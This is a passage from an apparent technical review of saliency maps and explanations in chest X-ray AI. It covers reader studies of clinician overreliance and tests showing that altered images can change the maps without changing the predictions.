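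Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but largely accept this objection for images, where a single pixel has no meaning and nobody can know whether the shape a doctor recognises is the one the model responded to. They think it applies less to other data, since an explanation that singles out a patient's glucose level is easier to check. They also argue that doctors can weigh a map against blood tests and symptoms, and that doctors who question individual predictions can reveal a wider fault. The second argument is stronger. A doctor who reports an odd map has started an audit, even if the map settled nothing about that patient. Weighing a map against blood tests makes sense only if the map adds evidence beyond the score, and in the tests of these maps it added almost none.

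*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) goes further and defends explanations for individual decisions. Critics object that such explanations only approximate what the model did. The paper argues that human experts also explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and that doctors rely on those explanations anyway. It also cites a reader study in which radiologists who saw maps were more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice.

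In a network with a pooling head, the class activation map accounts for the score exactly, apart from the bias, yet it still did not indicate when the model was wrong. This suggests that the dispute over approximation is partly irrelevant. The reader study is harder to dismiss because it measured what doctors did, which Chapagai and colleagues did not. But a benefit at one hospital, with one model and one mix of errors, may not apply at another, given that the relation between maps and correctness changed direction between NIH and Hanoi.

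The objections are much weaker against audits, where the developer can check a suspicion against known labels and edited images. A method used for audits must pass the randomisation test, but it need not match radiologists' outlines, because the auditor may be looking for heat in the wrong place. Cinà and colleagues add that developers can use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may miss a shortcut.

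Before using maps as a warning for individual patients, a hospital would have to collect labelled local cases and show that its check works on them. Chapagai and colleagues think such cases are better used to choose the threshold again and recalibrate the model's confidence.

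## How clinicians act on AI advice with a map beside it

Chapagai and colleagues measured what maps contain, but had no doctors read them. Researchers test how doctors use maps through reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose the same patients under different conditions. Many of these studies can't isolate the map's effect because the clinicians never saw the AI's advice without a map.

### Separating the map from the advice

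A product that flags an X-ray and overlays a saliency map gives the doctor both advice and an explanation. Researchers have to give the same advice with and without the map to isolate its effect. They also have to include wrong advice, because a map that only makes doctors agree with the AI more often will look useful when the AI is usually right.

Suppose an AI answers yes or no to pneumonia for 100 patients and is right about 90. Doctors who see only its answers follow 80% of them, whether right or wrong. They diagnose 72 of the 90 patients correctly by agreeing and 2 of the other 10 by disagreeing, a total of 74. If adding a map raises the share of answers they follow to 90%, again regardless of whether the AI is right, the total rises to 82, although the doctors catch only one of the AI's ten errors instead of two. In a study that used 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the doctors would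 diagnose 50 patients correctly with or without the map.

In the 2026 study of collapsed lungs mentioned earlier, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, three specialists and three residents judged each X-ray unaided, then looked at it again with the software's heat map and gave a final answer. The residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. The specialists' sensitivity hardly changed, but their specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. The software gave its advice through the heat map, which used the same colours for nodules, consolidation and collapsed lung, with no label to distinguish them. Because the doctors never saw the advice without the map, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the map, from the advice or from a second look at the image.

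In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) made only the first of the two comparisons. They gave 223 doctors in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Half of each doctor's cases, chosen at random, also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. A senior radiologist added the arrows, which resemble the annotations of many commercial products.

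The researchers could analyse six of the eight cases. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Among the 106 radiologists, the gain was 3.41 points and not statistically significant. The radiologists were already right so often that they had little room to improve, though the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers scored doctors as accurate when they agreed with it. The result would therefore have been the same if the arrows had persuaded doctors to agree without looking at the X-ray. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal case, and they warn that doctors in their previous experiment with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong advice.

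The experiment also tested whether the supposed source of the advice matters. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Across the whole group, doctors agreed more often with the same correct diagnosis when it was labeled as coming from an AI, though the difference was not significant within either specialty. Doctors' agreement with advice may therefore depend on how it is presented as well as on what it contains.

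### Maps from a deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment that is the most informative test of how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

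All participants first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw six patients with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps beside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The biased models relied on shortcuts that the researchers had built in. One of them gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its network had learned to estimate age from the X-ray, and the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heat maps showed this because they highlighted the collar bones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones is a sign of age.

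Without AI, the participants' accuracy across the three diagnoses was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how accuracy changed with AI.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
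| Biased model with map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Biased predictions hurt participants' performance much more than standard predictions helped it. Participants did 2.3 points better on the biased predictions with maps than without them, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have undone more than half of the damage, or they may have added to it. The experiment does rule out that maps reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. On standard predictions, the gain from maps was also small, at 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals with and without maps overlap by about two-thirds of their length.

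This was an easier test than most clinicians would face in practice. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, the maps of wrong flags looked as good as those of correct ones, whereas here the map highlighted bones that have no bearing on pneumonia. Clinicians who saw such a map still often followed the prediction. Jabbour attributes this to the need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees colour on the ribs has to know that the colour marks the model's evidence, that pneumonia doesn't show in bone, and that they should therefore disregard the score. A busy reader may instead assume that the overlay is imprecise, which is often true of coarse maps.

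The experiment is a limited guide to pneumonia diagnosis. The accuracy figures combine three diagnoses, and participants could see symptoms and laboratory results that a radiologist at a workstation may not. They completed an online survey and were not responsible for real patients. Each also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little opportunity to notice that the maps repeatedly highlighted the bones.

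### Simple trust

In 2022, another US experiment compared two kinds of explanation for the same chest X-ray advice. Its 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a fictional AI called ChestAId, which was correct on six and wrong on two, chosen at random. The cases came from the set that Gaube and colleagues used, so the two experiments do not provide independent evidence about X-rays in general.

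One group of doctors saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside an example image of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The doctors could accept the advice, modify it, or reject it and write their own diagnosis.

| Advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 diagnoses right (92.8%) | 617 of 723 right (85.3%) |
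| Wrong | 45 of 191 right (23.6%) | 62 of 238 right (26.1%) |

Doctors diagnosed more accurately with boxes than with example images when the advice was correct, and the difference was highly significant. With wrong advice, both groups misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the time. The wrong advice was pneumonia in four of the eight cases, where the patients actually had a normal X-ray, fluid in the lungs or a collapsed lung. Doctors given this advice reached the right diagnosis in only 53 of 225 readings (24%).

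When the advice was wrong, readers did 2.5 points worse with boxes than with example images, but the difference was not significant. Only 429 readings had wrong advice, compared with 1,306 with correct advice. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the experiment can't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally safe.

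To explain why boxes did better with correct advice, the researchers proposed a measure they call simple trust, or "reliance without verification". It divides how closely the doctor's final diagnosis matches the advice by the seconds spent considering it. Accepting the advice in full after 10 seconds gives a higher value than doing so after 40. A quick rejection gives a large negative value, and a slow decision either way gives a value near zero.

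Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was correct or wrong. This suggests that boxes made doctors quicker to agree even when they shouldn't have. Doctors spent about four seconds less on advice with boxes. They did not noticeably slow down when the advice was wrong.

Timing alone can't prove that doctors accepted the advice without checking it, as the term "simple trust" implies. Checking a box takes a glance at one part of the image, while checking an example means comparing two X-rays, so a doctor could be faster with a box and still have checked it. Higher simple trust for wrong advice is harder to explain that way, but even for wrong advice the accuracy of the two groups did not differ detectably. Simple trust works best as a warning sign to investigate, and the number of wrong diagnoses that doctors accept is a better measure of harm.

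Two features of the design limit what we can learn from this experiment about saliency maps. Radiologists drew all the boxes, including those that supported wrong advice, so the boxes were tidier and more plausible than most computed maps. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI and no group that received advice without an explanation. The researchers asked doctors to open each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not record a diagnosis at that point, so nobody knows how many of the wrong diagnoses came from doctors who would have been right without the advice.

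The benefit of boxes also depended on the reader and the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, doctors who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the stated confidence was 80% or more. Radiologists benefited only at lower confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high-confidence advice sway non-radiologists, and that radiologists distrust examples shown with low-confidence advice. However, the researchers had drawn more precise boxes and chosen more typical example images for high-confidence advice, so stated confidence and explanation quality changed together.

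### When the explanation and the advice don't match

The studies so far looked only at whether doctors had an explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) also measured how good each explanation was. Its 85 participants, recruited mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania, ranged from medical students to doctors training in radiology. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both.

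The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right for 70% of the X-rays. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They believed each condition used a different AI, but the same classifier produced all the advice.

Three experienced radiologists had already decided whether each piece of advice was right and rated, from 1 to 7, how correct the clinical information in each explanation was. This rating does not measure faithfulness, since a map can mark a real opacity that the model ignored. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating into good and poor, which gives four combinations of right or wrong advice with a good or poor explanation.

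| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the AI flags pneumonia in a healthy patient and the map marks the shoulder | Misleading: the AI calls a patch of collapsed lung pneumonia and the map marks the patch |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: the patient has pneumonia on the left and the map marks the right side | Convincing: the patient has pneumonia and the map marks the opacity |

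The names come from Kayser and colleagues, and the pneumonia examples illustrate them. Revealing and convincing explanations point the reader towards the right answer, while misleading and confusing ones point away from it.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but explanations had opposite effects in different types of case. In misleading and confusing cases, participants who saw a map were 4.9 points less accurate than those who saw only the advice. In revealing and convincing cases, participants who saw both a map and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those with advice alone, 4.5 points more accurate than those with only a map and 7.1 points more accurate than those with only text. Kayser and colleagues give the 6.3-point gain as 4.3 points in another passage. With either figure, a map alone raised accuracy by at most about 2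 points over no explanation when it matched the advice.

Maps had their largest advantage over written explanations when the AI's advice was wrong, with participants who saw a map 6.2 points more accurate than those who read an explanation. Participants who correctly rejected the advice rated worse maps as more useful, apparently because a map that marked an irrelevant area helped them see that the AI was mistaken. The University of Michigan team had hoped for this effect.

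When the AI was right, participants who saw a poor map were 6.6 points less accurate than those who saw a poor written explanation, because they were more likely to reject the AI's advice. A clinician who treats an odd map as a reason for doubt will catch some errors but also reject some correct diagnoses. Whether this helps on balance depends on how often odd maps accompany wrong advice in the clinician's hospital.

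In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues report that explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of correct advice. This seems to conflict with Chapagai and colleagues' finding that maps of wrong flags were as concentrated on the chest as maps of correct ones, but their measure, enrichment, ignores where on the chest the heat falls. Kayser and colleagues' radiologists also judged the advice before rating the explanation, and they answered a differently worded question if they thought the advice was wrong. Having decided that the AI had erred, they may have rated its map lower than a clinician who didn't yet know the answer would.

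The researchers also chose the 80 X-rays so that explanations of every quality would appear about equally often. Their overall averages therefore do not predict what would happen in a clinic, where one of the four combinations might be rare. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, some differences were no longer significant, but the gain from combining a map and text in revealing and convincing cases remained.

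### Written explanations

Several newer systems give written explanations, which can name the sign that a map only locates. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, however, written explanations produced the most overreliance, meaning that participants followed the AI when it was wrong. Participants agreed with 67.3% of the advice that came with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong but the text contained mostly correct information, they were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree than participants who saw no explanation.

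The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it read like a colleague's writing. It gave details such as location, size and alternative diagnoses, and a reader could recognise each one in the image and still accept a wrong conclusion. Adding a map removed the disadvantage of text. When the advice was wrong, participants given both text and a map were 7.3 points more accurate than those given text alone, perhaps because they could compare the description with the area the map highlighted.

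Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more favourable result for text. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each from CT or MRI scans and a short history. A control group worked alone. The other three groups each saw a different kind of output from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

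Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, a format that resembles how doctors normally reason, were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

The list also produced the most overreliance. When its first diagnosis and its reasoning were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% for a single diagnosis. Radiologists were therefore about as likely to follow a wrong answer with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis.

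Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this also removed the cases where support made the most difference.

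The disagreement with Kayser and colleagues may have several causes. Spitzer and colleagues tested qualified radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, who could check each step of the reasoning, while most of Kayser and colleagues' participants were students or junior doctors. The radiologists also had to write their own diagnosis, which takes more thought than agreeing or disagreeing with one. And a long chain of reasoning offers more places to spot a mistake than a sentence or two.

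There is little evidence about longer reasoning for chest X-rays. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that comments on the airways, lungs, heart and bones in turn before listing its findings. Two radiologists tried it on ten X-rays. They first wrote a report unaided, then saw the AI's list of findings, and finally saw its full reasoning with a draft report. For abnormal X-rays, the time per report fell from about 5.5 minutes to about 2.5.

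The readers could copy the draft report and were looking at the same X-ray for the third time, so the reasoning may account for little of the time saved. They also agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions. But people who have been misled usually don't know it, and the study included no deliberately wrong advice to test this.

The model's training is another reason for caution. Myronenko and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 100,000 radiology reports in the style of radiologists thinking aloud, then trained their own model to imitate the result. In the next stage of training, they rewarded the model for a correct list of findings in the right format and penalised it for writing too little. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true or had led to the findings. Like a saliency map, the model's written reasoning can therefore be plausible without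 being faithful.

### What clinicians say and what they do

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. Participants liked heat maps least of the visual explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated heat maps 2.73 for being understandable, compared with 3.67 for a box and 3.24 for an X-ray with no explanation. They also expected heat maps to slow them down. A box combined with a written report got the highest rating, 4.18.

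The survey also showed each participant one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with every kind of explanation. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the participants' preferred explanation, a box and a report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The ranking of methods is weak evidence because each method had only one wrong diagnosis, so a single difficult X-ray could have made a method look dangerous. The finding that participants often accepted wrong diagnoses under their preferred method is stronger, because the larger experiments support it.

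Preference and performance differed more clearly in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. On average, participants ranked the AI with written explanations first and the AI with maps last, behind the AI without explanations. They guessed that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Yet when the advice was wrong, they made more mistakes with text than with maps. A hospital that chose between the two based on its doctors' preferences would therefore have picked the one that led to more overreliance.

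Doctors may also change their behaviour without noticing. In the ChestAId experiment, doctors worked faster with boxes and, when the advice was correct, were more accurate, but they did not rate the advice as more useful or feel more confident in their diagnosis. Arrows had little effect on confidence in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Clinicians' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on a map.

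Many researchers nevertheless measure trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of images and other medical data. Explanations increased trust in five studies, made no difference in three, and had mixed effects in two. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that more trust is not a benefit in itself, since trusting wrong advice too much and correct advice too little both lead to errors.

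Such counts also depend on what the reviewers accept as a measure of trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the experiment with arrows among those that found no effect. But its participants rated the quality of advice with arrows a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and that rating included a question about how much they trusted the source.

A larger review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found an increase. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Of the two studies where explanations helped, one showed doctors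 similar past cases and the other showed them arguments for and against a diagnosis, rather than simply adding an overlay.

Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. They also describe a study of 27 eye specialists, who often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. In an eye-tracking study that the review discusses separately, doctors did not look at the explanations any longer when the AI's advice was unsafe, and a map can't serve as a warning if doctors pay it no extra attention in such cases.

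### Why the results differ

The four main experiments used different explanations, different readers and different comparisons.

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Advice | Effect when the advice was sound | Effect when it was wrong or biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 223 doctors, nearly half of them radiologists | Arrows added by a radiologist | Always right | 5.66 points better than no arrows for non-radiologists, 3.41 for radiologists (not significant) | Not tested |
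| University of Michigan | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat maps from the models | Half standard, half biased | Gain of 4.4 points with maps, 2.9 without | Loss of 9.1 points with maps, 11.3 without (not significant) |
| ChestAId | 220 doctors, 60% of them radiologists | Boxes drawn by radiologists | 75% right | 7.5 points better than example images | 2.5 points worse than example images (not significant) |
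| Kayser and colleagues | 85 students and doctors | Grad-CAM maps | 70% right | Poor maps 6.6 points worse than poor text | 6.2 points better than text |

When the advice was correct, marks made by a radiologist helped most. Those marks were in the right place, so nearly all of them were convincing in Kayser and colleagues' terms. Computed maps are less precise and sometimes mark the wrong area, and their average benefit was smaller. Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result outside chest imaging. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, a further gain that was not significant. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

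The studies also used different kinds of wrong advice. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists devised both the wrong advice and boxes that made it plausible, so the boxes gave readers little reason for doubt. Readers could find a reason for doubt in the Michigan maps, but only if they recognised that colour on bone meant the model was using the wrong evidence. Kayser and colleagues used a classifier's real mistakes, and some of their maps were plainly poor.

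Their participants also had more encouragement to examine the maps. After every X-ray, they had to rate how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, and those in the top fifth for accuracy earned double pay. They saw 20 maps in a row, so they could learn what an ordinary one looked like. The Michigan clinicians saw six, half of them from a biased model. This difference could explain why bad maps seemed to help readers in one experiment and had no significant effect in the other, but nobody has tested it by varying only the instructions.

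Some experiments compared maps only with other kinds of explanation, which makes their results harder to interpret. Clinicians did better with maps than with text when the advice was wrong, but this could be because text increased overreliance, not because maps reduced it. Similarly, the ChestAId result could mean that boxes helped doctors or that example images confused them. Only experiments with an advice-only group can separate these possibilities, and the Michigan experiment was by far the largest of those that included wrong advice.

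A mammography experiment came to a similar conclusion. Ud Din and colleagues report that, across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical information about the finding. In the reader study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, by contrast, maps helped radiologists overrule wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues' results suggest how both could be true. Readers can use the maps to find errors if most wrong advice in a study comes with a visibly poor map, but not if the maps look sensible whether the advice is right or wrong.

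Experience matters too, though not in a consistent way. Arrows helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine more than radiologists, and the software for collapsed lungs raised sensitivity for residents but not for specialists. People with less training have more to gain from being shown where to look, but they are also less able to tell when the location is wrong. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists rated correct advice much more useful than wrong advice, while other doctors rated the two more similarly.

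All of these experiments used past cases, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. The closest evidence from routine care comes from an emergency department that gave 45 doctors an AI's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with Grad-CAM maps. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. Doctors treating patients may rely on AI advice less than survey participants do, which would limit both a map's benefits and its harms.

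## How a map can change while detection performance stays the same

The clinicians in these experiments had to assume that the map they saw was the right one for the model and the X-ray. Tests of detection performance cannot confirm this, because they use only scores and labels.

### One total, many layouts

In a network with a pooling head, the values of the class activation map add up to HW(z − b), as derived earlier. Maps with different layouts can therefore give the same raw score. The table shows the map from the 2×2 example beside three others with the same total.

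| Cell | Original map | Evidence moved | Evidence spread out | Large values that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Bottom right | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raw score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Moving the 4 in the first feature map from the top-left cell to the top-right moves the evidence. The feature map's average is still 1, so the raw score stays at 0.95 and the final score at 0.72. A network with several outputs computes them all from the same averages, so the scores for the other findings would not change either. In the last column, the averages change to 3.25 and 5, but the effects cancel because 1 × 3.25 − 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 is again 0.95. Grad-CAM would drop the −10 and show one hot cell, without showing that there was almost as much evidence against pneumonia as for it.

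A real map can vary far more while the scores stay the same. On a 10×10 grid, one equation constrains 100 values. An Integrated Gradients map of a 320×320-pixel X-ray has 102,400 values, and again only their total has to match the scores. Adding up the values is a useful check on the software, but a map that highlights the wrong area can still pass. For the vision transformer described earlier, the score does not determine even the total.

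If two patients have the same opacity in opposite lungs, their maps should highlight different lungs, though their scores may well be the same. A map is worrying when its highlighted area moves but the visible signs of disease have not. This is arithmetically possible, but it takes an experiment to show whether it happens in a trained network.

### Testing maps and predictions together

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They tested seven ways of making maps: the input gradient, the input gradient multiplied by the pixel values, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI. They checked each for sensitivity and robustness. Sensitivity here means that a map should change when a change in the image substantially alters the prediction, which is unrelated to the share of sick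 patients a model flags. Robustness means that a map should stay the same when the image changes in a way that affects neither its content nor the prediction.

The researchers used 191,229 frontal X-rays from CheXpert, 191,027 for training and validation and only 202 for testing. They trained two networks, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, to detect atelectasis, enlarged hearts, consolidation, oedema and fluid around the lung, but not pneumonia. Consolidation is the closest finding to pneumonia, but the main results are averages over all five findings. The mechanism doesn't depend on the finding, so pneumonia maps are probably vulnerable too, though these results don't show by how much.

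Zhang and colleagues introduced the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) to put both properties on one scale. They measured how much each X-ray's prediction and saliency map changed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. PSC is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of changes. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the researchers regard values above 0.5 as high.

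Suppose the predictions for four X-rays change by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If their maps change by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, PSC is 1. If the maps instead change by 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, PSC is −0.2, and we can infer little about how much a map changed from how much its prediction changed.

In the robustness test, both networks kept their AUROC of 0.88 on the altered X-rays, whichever map method was being tested, but the maps changed greatly. Their structural similarity to the original maps was between 0.32 and 0.54, where 1 means identical. (The paper's text gives 0.51 as the maximum, but its results table includes 0.53 and 0.54.) The heat shifted towards an area that the researchers had chosen in advance and that was irrelevant to the finding. In one example, the probability of atelectasis stayed at about 58% while the heat moved in the maps from all seven methods. The highest PSC the researchers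 report for robustness is 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25.

In the sensitivity test, the opposite happened, and the maps stayed similar to the originals while detection performance fell. AUROC dropped from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the networks ranked nearly every patient with a finding below the patients without it. One patient's predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, yet the map highlighted much the same regions. The highest PSC reported here is 0.25, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.38.

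The table gives the similarities for the two networks. For rough comparison, its last column gives the average similarity between the maps of two different patients in the pneumonia data of Arun and colleagues.

| Method | Similarity to original map, AUROC still 0.88 | Similarity to original map, AUROC 0.01 to 0.05 | Similarity between two patients' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.200 |
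| Input gradient × image | 0.53–0.54 | 0.78–0.79 | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.542 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38–0.40 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.564 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.212 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.315 |
| XRAI | 0.47–0.48 | 0.78–0.87 | 0.646 |

By this measure, altering an X-ray changed its Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI maps more than switching to another patient's X-ray would have. The input gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps changed less than they would have between patients, but these maps are speckled, so two patients' maps already have little in common. The comparison spans different datasets and networks, so only the large differences count as evidence.

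### How much the experiment proves

These similarities and AUROCs are better evidence than PSC, which ignores the size of the changes. If the maps in the example above had changed by only 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, the PSC would still be 1, though no reader could see the difference. In the robustness test, the predictions hardly changed, so there was almost no variation for the map changes to correlate with, and a PSC near zero is unsurprising.

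Some of the low sensitivity also comes from how software draws maps. Rescaling hides an overall fall in the evidence, and Grad-CAM hides a rise in the evidence against a finding, so a prediction can drop without visibly changing the map. A performance test on the same images would immediately reveal a collapse in AUROC. The robustness result is more serious because such a test cannot reveal it.

Even the robustness result is open to objection, because the researchers compared each new map with the earlier map, not with the evidence the network used. The network may have relied on a different part of the altered X-ray and happened to reach the same score, in which case the new map would be faithful. Covering the highlighted area and scoring the image again would help to show whether this happened. The distinction matters little to a doctor, because the X-ray looks the same as before and the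 map no longer highlights the opacity that a reader would assume explains the score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without knowing its design or learned weights. On the four findings it shared with their own networks, including consolidation, its average AUROC fell by 8.6% on altered X-rays, while the similarity between its new and original maps stayed above 0.88. The drop was statistically significant but much smaller than the collapse in the researchers' own networks, and maps would be expected to change less when most predictions change little. These figures, from the sensitivity test, show that the prototype's maps could fail to reflect worse predictions, not that they could change while detection performance stayed the same.

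The researchers repeated both tests with a third network on 7,022 brain MRI images and reached similar conclusions, so the problem isn't confined to X-rays. But in all these tests they were looking for images on which the map and the prediction would not change together. Ordinary noise seldom has that effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, compared Grad-CAM maps before and after adding noise to the images. With mild noise the correlation stayed above 90%, and with heavier noise the maps deteriorated along with the model's confidence. Some methods are less stable. The review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* reports that minor disturbances changed some maps by more than 40%, and that Guided Backpropagation was one of the two most vulnerable methods.

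### Whether radiologists could tell

Two radiologists tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs, which showed an original and its altered version in random order. They had first studied another 150 pairs with the answers marked. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right for 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years was right for 63 (23.3%).

Someone who guessed every time would be right on about half the pairs, or 135, and would score between 119 and 151 in 95% of such tests. The more experienced reader's score of 121 falls within that range, so it is consistent with guessing. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the alterations are hard to see.

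The other reader's 63 correct answers are far fewer than guessing would produce. Someone who had to choose every time could score that low only by telling many of the images apart and consistently picking the wrong one, which would be odd after training with marked pairs. If the reader could decline to answer and each refusal counted as an error, guessing on 126 pairs would yield 63 correct answers. But the paper's description of the test includes no such option, so the 23.3% has no clear explanation.

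Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two readers reflects experience. Neither did better than chance, so the test provides no evidence that experience helps. In a related test with wholly synthetic X-rays, described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), years of experience did not correlate with accuracy. Both readers in the 270-pair test were members of the research team, and two people are too few to represent radiologists in general.

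The test also had the radiologists judge only the X-rays, not the maps. A map that highlighted a corner of the image might have made them suspicious even though the X-ray looked normal.

### Changes nobody intended

A software update can also change a map. Chapagai and colleagues trained their transformer with one version of a programming library and analysed it with another, which handled numerical precision differently in the attention step. Scores differed by a median of less than 0.001 and a maximum of 0.19, and 553 of 305,676 decisions at the training hospital changed. The AUROC for each finding still agreed to three decimals. The comparison did not include maps, so it shows only that an update can change scores and decisions with no visible change in AUROC.

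Retraining a model can also change its maps, as Arun and colleagues found with two pneumonia networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) attributes such differences between training runs to data shuffling and random initial weights. A doctor who sees the highlighted area shift after an update can't tell whether the model is now using different evidence.

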